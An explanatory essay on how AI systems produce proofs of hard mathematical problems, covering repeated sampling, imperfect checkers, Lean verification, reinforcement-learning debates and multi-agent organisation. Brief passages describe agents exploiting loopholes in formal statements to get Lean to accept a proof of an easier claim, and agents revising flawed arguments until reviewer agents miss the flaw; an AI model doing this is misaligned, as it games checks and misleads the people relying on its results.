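# One Mind or Many Agents: How AI Solutions to Hard Problems Are Produced, Credited and Read as Evidence of Capability

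## What is being asked, and the five sources of a result

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together produced the proof 88 hours after the first agent started. Four weeks later, OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. Most of these came from one agent answering one prompt, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

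Mathematicians have used computers for decades to calculate and to work through long lists of cases. AI systems that write whole proofs of new theorems are much newer. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* puts the turning point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to use their models on ten research-level questions, and the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Seven months later, there was a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The debate has since moved from whether AI can prove new theorems to what goes into those proofs.

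### Models, agents and proof checking

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of internal numbers, which its makers have adjusted until it predicts text well. Further training rewards it for, among other things, correct answers to problems that a computer can mark. The finished model takes in a prompt, meaning a question or instruction, and writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. The same model can therefore respond to the same prompt with a sound argument on one attempt and a broken one on the next, so it makes sense to ask more than once.

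A model reasons largely by writing, so the number of tokens it writes (its output tokens) roughly measures the work done. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, or nearly 100 billion words. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that an average October result used 1 to 20 million, but stresses that this estimate is very rough.

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. An agent is one running copy of a model that can also use tools and act over many steps. The tools come from the scaffold, ordinary software wrapped around the model. When the model writes a request to run a program, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the text the model is working from, and lets the model continue. This loop can repeat many times. A scaffold may also store notes, assign roles or carry messages between agents. Many agents that work on one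 problem at the same time and can exchange messages form an agent group. The members of the Navier–Stokes group were copies of one model (OpenAI swapped in a further-trained version partway through), so they were much more alike than 10,000 mathematicians would be.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A person or model writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the code only if each step follows logically from what came before. People must still make sure that the theorem in the code means the same thing as the theorem mathematicians wanted, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Sometimes this check is quick. One of the October results concerns the zeta function, whose behaviour determines how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note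 that the result's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but the check doesn't show how the proof was found. A proof that took one agent an afternoon passes the same check as one that took thousands of agents a week.

### Three questions

In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what counts as an AI discovery. That question contains at least three others.

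How the result came about is a question of historical fact. Anyone with the complete logs, prompts and bills could answer it, provided the bills included the failed attempts.

Who deserves credit depends both on facts and on conventions about what a person earns by inventing a method, choosing a problem or finishing someone else's argument. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician, and his colleagues came up with a new proof idea while talking to a version of Google's Gemini model. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?" Vakil asked Quanta Magazine. A transcript of the conversation might not settle the question, because it wouldn't show how much credit each contribution deserves.

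Saying what the result shows about the AI's ability means predicting what the same system would do with the next problem, with a tenth of the money, or with nobody helping.

The credit a contributor deserves for a result may not match the ability it showed. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project that hunts for enormous prime numbers, names as discoverer the person whose computer tested the right candidate. That seems fair as credit, but it is no evidence that the computer was more capable than the others, which ran much the same test. A model that completes a method two people invented may owe them most of the credit and still have shown great ability, if the inventors had tried and failed to find the missing step. The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes is partly of this kind.

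People often shift from one question to another without noticing. When AI systems began to solve problems posed by Paul Erdős, some mathematicians pointed out that one solution looked much like earlier human work. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, quoted by The New York Times in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, compared the AI to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test without deeply understanding it. The resemblance concerns how the solution came about, while Tao's comparison judges the AI's ability. Inferring the second from the first requires an extra premise, roughly that the system would have failed if the similar work had not existed. That may well have been true of the Erdős solution, but the resemblance alone does not establish it.

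### Five places a result can come from

A result depends first on what the model can do in a single attempt, meaning one agent's try at a problem from start to finish without help from other tries. The chance that such an attempt succeeds is the single-attempt success rate, usually written *p*. It depends on the model, the problem and how long the agent may work. The same model might have a *p* of one half on one conjecture and one in a million on a related one.

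The number of attempts is another source of a result, because a low *p* matters less if someone pays for many attempts. A company can try one problem thousands of times, or it can try thousands of problems once or twice each and announce the ones it solved. The October release was closer to the second approach. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. In either case, a reader who sees only the successes cannot work out *p* from them.

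Exchanging messages differs from simply making more attempts, because separate attempts waste whatever the failed ones got right. If one agent proves a useful lemma and then gets stuck, another agent in the group can use the lemma and continue. Messages can also spread a bad idea or lead every agent to try the same approach. Agents sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work, but that count doesn't show how much the messages helped.

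Human guidance during the work covers everything people do between the first prompt and the final proof. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture in optimisation theory that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained sound pieces, and Ryu checked each proof and fed the sound pieces back. Light guidance can also matter. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* includes an appendix of prompt patterns meant to simulate the staff's manual interactions with the models, which suggests that those interactions made a difference.

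Another source is earlier human research. The model has been trained on a good part of the mathematical literature, an agent may look up papers while it works, and a person may put a known method in the prompt. This source is partly included in the first, because a model's ability on a single attempt already draws on a great deal of other people's mathematics. In the Navier–Stokes case, the earlier research used was unusually specific. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and a rival pair of researchers relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

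The five sources overlap. During the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each agent group, then prompted the groups again with that material. This is exchange between agents, but it is also human guidance, because people decided when to do it.

### The same announcement four times

Suppose four companies each announce "our AI has solved problem X", where X is a conjecture about networks that has been open since the 1990s. Each posts a proof that Lean accepts.

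| Company | Success rate of one attempt | Attempts | Exchange | Human guidance | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 in 2 | 2 | none | staff typed in the problem | textbooks |
| Birch | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | none | staff typed in the problem | textbooks |
| Cedar | close to zero | one run by a group of 300 agents | agents shared lemmas for four days | staff once told the group to drop a weak approach | textbooks |
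| Dale | 1 in 10, with the help listed here | 20 | none | a mathematician marked errors in every draft | a 2023 paper that proved all but the last step |

Suppose all four companies are now given a problem Y of about the same difficulty. Ash types it in and has a good chance of a proof by the evening. Birch must buy thousands of attempts again and needs a reliable way to find the three or so good proofs it can expect among almost 6,000 bad ones. Cedar needs the whole group and somebody who can recognise a weak approach. Dale may have to wait until a person writes an equally helpful paper about Y. Nobody could tell from the headline and the Lean file alone which company was in which position.

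For Dale, there is no clear answer to what percentage of the proof came from the model and what percentage came from the people. Suppose there would have been no proof without the 2023 paper, and none without the mathematician. Then both were necessary, and asking for their shares is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The question of what would have happened with one ingredient missing or reduced does have an answer, at least in principle.

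### One able mind, or mass trial

Most public comment on the 2026 results leans towards one of two simple accounts. In the first, the model is in effect a single, very able mathematician, and everything else is support.

The October release is the obvious evidence for this view. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. Leech and colleagues convert that to between $100 and $1,000 and conclude that it rules out swarms of 10,000 agents, though they add that the zeta-function result came from a different procedure and presumably cost far more. For ten results from the previous August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all the solutions at roughly $2,000, which may not include problems the model failed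 to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers.

The able-mind account also has an argument from arithmetic. A short proof might be 5,000 tokens long, and if a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible texts is a 1 followed by 25,000 zeros. No budget is large enough to try more than a negligible fraction of them blindly. Something has to guide almost every step, and the account holds that whatever does so deserves to be called mathematical ability.

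The rival account is that companies get these results by paying for a large number of attempts. Awan suggests that AI may have become "an incredibly scalable research workforce" rather than a genius. The cost of the Navier–Stokes work fits this account. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for OpenAI's whole attempt on the Millennium problems would cost $15 million at public prices for its GPT-6 Astra model.

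Trial also happens in the choice of problems. Earlier in 2026 Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Scientific American describes companies searching the literature for open problems their models can solve, and finding easy ones that had been considered hard. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that such problems exist because experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for difficulty.

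Defenders of this account can grant the point about 25,000 zeros, because they think the agents try different approaches rather than type at random. On their view, each attempt needs only the competence of a well-read graduate student who never gets tired. With enough attempts and a checker as strict as Lean, one succeeds, and it looks inspired to outsiders.

Some evidence supports both sides. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found an unexpected structure in a family of mathematical objects that people had studied for decades. Nicolás Libedinsky, one of the mathematicians involved, said that a human who had reasoned that way would be "an extremely creative human". But AlphaEvolve is designed to work by trial on a large scale, writing computer programs and evolving them to find better ones.

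Limited disclosure has helped both accounts persist. The day after the October release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the failure rate. He overstated the complaint about the failure rate, since OpenAI had published statistics on how many problems it attempted. His complaint about the procedure is stronger, because only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

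Rerunning the Navier–Stokes effort with 100 agents instead of 10,000 would distinguish the two accounts better than more commentary would. If one able mind did the work, the smaller group should also reach a proof, but later. If the proof depended on a very large number of attempts, the smaller group would most likely find no proof unless it ran about 100 times as long.

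## Many separate attempts and a way to check them

Whether 100 agents could have replaced 10,000 is partly a question of arithmetic. In the simplest case, every attempt starts from scratch and the agents share nothing. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged messages, so this case does not describe them, but it gives a baseline that exchange between agents must beat to be worthwhile.

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* separate attempts all fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance *P* that at least one succeeds is whatever is left:

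P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 10,000 attempts and a *p* of 1 in 10,000, *P* is about 63%. Success isn't certain because one success per batch is only an average, and some batches contain two or three while others contain none. *P* falls to about 1% with only 100 attempts at the same *p*, or with 10,000 attempts at a *p* of one in a million. If *p* is zero, *P* is zero for any number of attempts.

As long as *p* is small, *P* depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *k*. When the product is 1, *P* is 63%. When it is 3, as it was for Birch, the imaginary company that made 6,000 attempts with a success rate of 1 in 2,000, *P* is 95%. Making a model ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt therefore raises *P* about as much as making ten times as many attempts.

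### From one problem to hundreds

Companies rarely try a single problem. For a whole collection, the natural measure is coverage, the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves (also called pass@k). In 2024 Brown and colleagues published *Large Language Monkeys*, whose title nods to the proverbial monkeys at typewriters. They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and found that coverage kept climbing along a regular curve, a power law:

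−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the problems. Once coverage is high, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. Each doubling of attempts then shrinks that share by the same factor. If *b* is 1, the share halves, and if *b* is 0.3, it drops by about a fifth.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is odd, because the chance that all *k* attempts fail on any one problem is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They found this exponential decline on each of the 128 competition problems they checked, and the slower power law appeared only when they averaged across problems.

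The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. If 1,000 problems all have a *p* of one half, about one is still unsolved after ten attempts at each. If their *p* instead spreads evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still one half, but ten attempts leave about 91 unsolved, 100 leave about ten, and 1,000 leave about one. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, and progress then depends on how many problems have a very small *p*. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent *b* appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

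Data analysed in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) show how large the effect is in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves an average competition problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's October release. A second pass over the same 4,000 or so problems, with the same model and prompts, would probably produce fewer new results, because the first pass has already removed many of the problems with a high *p*.

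The spread of *p* also makes forecasting possible. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues used it to estimate the exponent about as well as ordinary curve-fitting did with 100 to 10,000 times as much computing. But if no attempt has solved a problem, its *p* might be one in a million or zero, and the record of failures would look the same, so any forecast for such problems depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

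### Copies of one model fail together

The formula treats attempts as independent. For a given model and problem, they are independent in one sense, because the software makes fresh random choices each time and one failure doesn't affect the next attempt. But nobody knows *p* for an open problem, and all the copies share the same value.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model can produce the idea a proof needs. If it can, each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1 in 1,000. If it can't, *p* is zero. The average success rate is then 1 in 2,000, and putting that average into the formula gives a more than 99% chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds. The actual chance is about 50%, and another million copies won't raise it above that, because in half of the possible cases no copy can produce the idea.

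After 1,000 failures here, the chance that the model lacks the idea has risen from 50% to about 73%, and after 5,000 it is above 99%. By then it makes more sense to change the model, the prompt or the material the model works from than to keep repeating the same attempt.

Changing the model may help less than one would hope. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates on individual problems. On 38 of the 128 problems, both succeeded less than 5% of the time. Splitting the attempts between the two models added 1.6 percentage points of success, compared with the five expected if they failed independently. Even a large and varied collection of systems can leave some problems unsolved. In a standard test of coding agents, 26 of the 500 software faults were not fixed by any of the 175 submitted systems.

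### Finding the right answer in the pile

So far the arithmetic has assumed that someone recognises a success when it comes. With 10,000 attempts, that is a job in itself. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts wrong ones at a rate *f*. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With a *p* of 1 in 10,000 and an *f* of 1 in 1,000, about 9% of accepted answers are correct. In a batch of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts on average one correct answer and ten wrong ones. The same error rate is excellent for easier problems, where more of the attempts are correct.

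| Success rate *p* of one attempt | At least one success in 10,000 attempts | Accepted answers that are correct, if *f* is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

As a rule of thumb, the checker's mistakes must be rarer than the model's successes. More attempts don't make up for a checker that errs more often, because accepted wrong answers increase in the same proportion as accepted right ones. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. Its success rate is the share in the table's last column multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^k, where *s* is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. In the third row, 100,000 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer, but the system would submit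 a correct one only 9% of the time.

Real results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct are similar. With 10,000 attempts per problem, at least one answer is correct for 98% of the competition problems, but choosing the most common answer solves about 43% of them.

Researchers have studied this most in computer code, because programmers already use tests, which are imperfect checkers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two collections of short programming tasks, each with its original tests and a much more thorough set. They used the original tests as the checker and the thorough set to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited tries, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model.

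Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for each correct program and subtracted between zero and eight points for each wrong one that passed the check. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with a high penalty it was zero. The tasks that remain after several failed attempts are the hard ones, and a program that passes the check on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

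The error rate *f* also depends on which model is being checked. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the tests rose from 1.5% for an early small model to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are closer to being right and harder to catch. This is consistent with the seemingly opposite result from Stroebl and colleagues, because a strong model also writes far fewer wrong programs, which makes its passing programs more trustworthy overall. Open problems in mathematics combine both problems, because *p* is small even for the best model and its mistakes look convincing.

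When other models do the checking, extra judges help if they make different mistakes, for the same reason that extra attempts do. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems, and a third of the answers fooled at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine votes instead of one vote slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors varied more, and nine votes added almost five percentage points when there were 64 candidate answers.

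### What Lean settles

When the question is whether a proof establishes its formal statement, Lean brings *f* close enough to zero to ignore. Every entry in the third column of the table then becomes 100%, and a system can submit a correct proof whenever one of its attempts contains one. This makes a *p* of 1 in 10,000 usable. Lean may reject a sound argument because of an error in the code, but this does less harm than a wrong acceptance because, as Stroebl and colleagues note, the system can generate more attempts until a correct one passes.

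Lean can check an argument only after it has been written as Lean code, and this can come late. According to Quanta Magazine, a different model formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in the 17 hours after the agents had found it. So the agents cannot have depended on a Lean check of the complete proof during their search, and something less strict must have guided them.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. A mistake in it affects every attempt, and more attempts make it more likely that an agent will exploit the mistake. Lean's standard library, for instance, defines any number divided by zero as zero. If the person who writes a statement forgets to exclude that case, the code may express a false claim or a much easier theorem than the one mathematicians care about. An agent that finds the loophole will produce a proof that Lean accepts, and with 10,000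 agents looking, one very probably will find it. But people need to inspect only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the main example of a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, and say that most domains lack one. Tests of ordinary software cover only the cases somebody thought of. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) lists physics, chemistry and finance among the fields where automatic marking is hard, along with any question that has an open-form answer. A computer can often mark a mathematical exercise by comparing a number with the known answer, but two correct explanations of a chemical reaction may have hardly a sentence in common, and the decisive test may be an experiment that no laboratory would run 10,000 times.

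### Does training add abilities or save attempts?

Developers also use repeated attempts and a checker to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each training problem, perhaps eight, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. The training software compares each mark with the average for that problem, then adjusts the model to make better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, no mark differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

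*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this as the standard way to produce long, effective reasoning, but one that works only where answers can be checked, mainly in mathematics and competitive programming. Since 2025 researchers have argued over whether it teaches a model to solve problems that were out of its reach or only helps it find in one attempt solutions it could already have found in many.

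Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, code and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the untrained "base" models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, they followed a model with 7 billion parameters (its internal numbers) through 450 training steps and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

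| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, success on the first attempt nearly tripled, but coverage shrank. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. Distillation, in which a small model learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger one, instead raised the small model's coverage at every number of attempts.

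#### Lucky answers

An AIME answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, so a model with many tries can reach it through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such answers had inflated the base models' scores. They counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct, which another language model judged several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain the results on those problems.

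Yue and colleagues had foreseen the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model got right, they found at least one valid line of reasoning in five cases out of six, but this is a very small sample. The result of Wen and colleagues depends on an imperfect judge. If the judge accepted too much faulty reasoning, it probably helped the base model, which more often reaches right answers that way. If it rejected untidy but valid arguments, it may have exaggerated the gap. On two easier benchmarks, the new measure showed little advantage for the trained model, and on a third, with many physics questions, training brought no improvement.

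#### More attempts and longer training

Supporters of reinforcement learning also argued that the earlier training runs were too short. The ProRL project trained models for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that they could do things their starting model could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested those models with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Out of roughly 3,400 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but lost 175 that the starting model solved. On a puzzle about colouring graphs, training raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, yet both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few tasks, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. All the larger models in the comparison also lost more questions than they gained, though by narrower margins.

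Later work has mostly found the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gave two models 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The base model solved 20 and the trained one 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run. That may have been a good business decision, but a model with a 1 in 100 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 about half the time, so the test could not show what either model was unable to do.

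Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, saw first-attempt success on school arithmetic problems rise from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 attempts rise from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already in the model before training. That seems right for most of the problems. But coverage rose here, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen it fall, so this kind of training does not always reduce coverage.

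#### Cases where training opened something new

The clearest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its puzzles use a programming language that no model could have seen, adapted from an old browser game about sorting robots. A small model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. All 12,800 attempts failed, which puts its average success rate below roughly 1 in 4,000.

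Ordinary training failed because a model has nothing to learn from if every answer is wrong. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Once this had raised the model's success rate slightly above zero, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed almost flat for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles. In related tests on simulations of bouncing balls, the trained models coped with harder versions and with new combinations of known skills, but did worst when a problem required a different kind of solution.

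Agents that use tools may be another exception. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that it could not solve before training and failed one that it could. They read this as a real expansion of capability, and the trained agent's lead did grow with the number of attempts. But the numbers are small, and a shift of a few questions can occur without any real change in ability. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three.

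Two controlled studies suggest why the results differ. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that coverage at 128 attempts grew only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were slightly harder than the model could comfortably solve. Problems that it had already mastered or that were far too hard added nothing. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model that had seen problems with two linked parts learned through reinforcement to handle three to five. A model that had the separate skills but had never seen them linked did not learn to link them. The paper acknowledges that other researchers have found the opposite. On the whole, this kind of training seems to need an occasional success or partial credit to start from, but it can then improve a model a great deal.

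#### What counts as new

Part of the disagreement is about what "can solve" means. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens. Strictly speaking, then, almost nothing is impossible for a base model, and "can solve" has meaning only for a stated number of attempts. Training that raises *p* from one in a billion to one in ten adds nothing new in this strict sense, but it reduces the average number of attempts needed from a billion to ten.

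These experiments mostly used small or medium-sized models (the largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters) and problems with known answers, so they give only indirect evidence about the unreleased models behind the 2026 results. But they suggest that the model that does best with one attempt may not do best with ten thousand. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the 2024 AIME, with 8,192 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved 28 of 30 problems and the earlier ProRL model solved 25.

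## What changes when agents exchange results

Keeping partial results can greatly reduce the work a proof takes. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and an agent has a 1 in 4 chance of proving each one on a given try. An attempt that must prove all ten in a row succeeds about once in a million. If agents save every lemma they prove, each lemma takes four tries on average, and the whole proof takes about 40.

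For this to work, someone must know which ten lemmas to prove, and something must check each lemma before other agents build on it. One agent that keeps good notes and works through the lemmas in turn also needs about 40 tries, so many agents aren't required. A group can be faster because its members can try several lemmas at once, and it may also add variety and criticism, but it uses tokens on messages.

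### Four ways to organise a group

A coordinator agent can split the task among other agents. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system of that name, in which a mathematician and a "project coordinator" agent first agree on a question and a list of goals. The coordinator then opens a workstream for each goal, and each workstream has its own coordinator that hands smaller jobs to sub-agents. In a demonstration about the largest sofa that fits round the corners of a corridor, one workstream searched the literature, another designed and wrote the software, and a third ran the search once the software was ready. All the agents write to shared files, but the project coordinator works mainly from reports, so it doesn't have to read everything. If it splits the problem badly, every agent below it works on the wrong thing.

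Another arrangement separates proposers from reviewers. In the AI co-mathematician, each workstream sends its report to several reviewer agents, which check the logic, references and code. The workstream revises the report and resubmits it to the same reviewers until they all approve or the workstream gives up and warns the user. A model may be able to catch mistakes made by a copy of itself. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report that models found errors in proofs of problems they could not solve themselves. The same models often declared their own proofs complete too early, so the team had one model rewrite every step and another audit the rewrite.

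Review can also go wrong. Zheng and colleagues saw agents revise a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer find the flaw. In other cases, the agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round.

Agents can also work together by adding to a shared store instead of sending each other messages. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known earlier example. Its store holds programs and their scores. The software picks some good programs and puts them in a prompt, a language model proposes changes, and an automatic test scores the new version. If the score is good, the new program joins the store, and the software can use it in later prompts. This method suits problems where an imperfect answer can be scored. An unfinished proof usually can't be, but a store of proofs can hold finished lemmas instead.

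The loosest arrangement is open competition among agents with different owners. EinsteinArena, which researchers from Together AI and Stanford launched in March 2026, offers 15 mathematical problems. Each has a public scoring program, a leaderboard from which anyone can download the best solution, and a forum. An agent can take the leading solution, improve it, score it on its owner's computer and submit it. Nobody assigns the work. The owners choose their own models and instructions, so the agents should be less likely than copies of one model to fail in the same way. But the agents are rivals, and one that shares a good idea may lose its place on the leaderboard.

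### How much time a group can save

Some steps have to wait for others. The length of the longest chain of such steps is the serial depth of a task, and no number of agents can shorten it. In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the consequence for computers with many processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can be split evenly among *N* agents and the rest cannot be split at all, the group finishes faster than one agent by a factor of

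S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours and 95% of it can be split among agents. With 10,000 agents, the 95 hours shrink to about 34 seconds, but the other five hours remain, so the job finishes only about 20 times faster.

| Share of the work that can be split | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 times faster | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 99 |
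| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 909 |

In the top row, 100 agents are almost as fast as 10,000. If all 10,000 run throughout, they use about 500 times as many agent-hours as one agent would need. The formula also overstates the speedup, because it assumes that messages take no time and that agents never duplicate work.

Amdahl's law concerns how long a given piece of work takes. It doesn't limit the chance of finding an idea, since thousands of agents can look for one separately. Once one of them has the idea, working it out may take a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. A large group may therefore be very useful during the search and nearly idle afterward.

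### Organisation or spending?

Groups usually write more than single agents, so a group may score higher because of the extra tokens rather than the exchange. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how to separate these effects, using data from Choi and colleagues (2025). A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But the five agents' most common answer before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Accuracy therefore rose by nearly eight points from asking five times, then fell by about three after the debate.

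PACE audits nine published studies in this way. On average, the groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower than a single agent that could make several attempts or use a similar budget. The groups had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer won against repeated attempts.

Even the comparison with five attempts is kind to the debate, because agents must also read each other's answers. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate attempts the same tokens would buy:

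k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt, and the prompt makes up the rest. If *r* is 0.8, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 26 separate attempts. The term K(K − 1) grows with the square of the group's size. If each of 10,000 agents read one message from every other agent, they would read about 100 million messages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that the group uses tokens on each message twice, once when an agent writes it and again when another reads it. Large groups therefore need coordinators or shared stores. The Navier–Stokes agents sent about 270 messages each.

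In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of group the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a debating group 38.0%, and a group that split the question into parallel parts 34.2%. Groups did better than the single agent with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning. They explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A message that an agent writes from its notes cannot contain more information about the answer than the notes do, and usually contains less. Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up when the material is so long or noisy that a single agent can't use it well.

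This explanation applies less well to open problems in mathematics. The statement and the axioms already determine whether a conjecture is true, so the agents lack computation rather than information in the theorem's sense. A message containing a proved lemma can save a great deal of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same distinction between information and computation.

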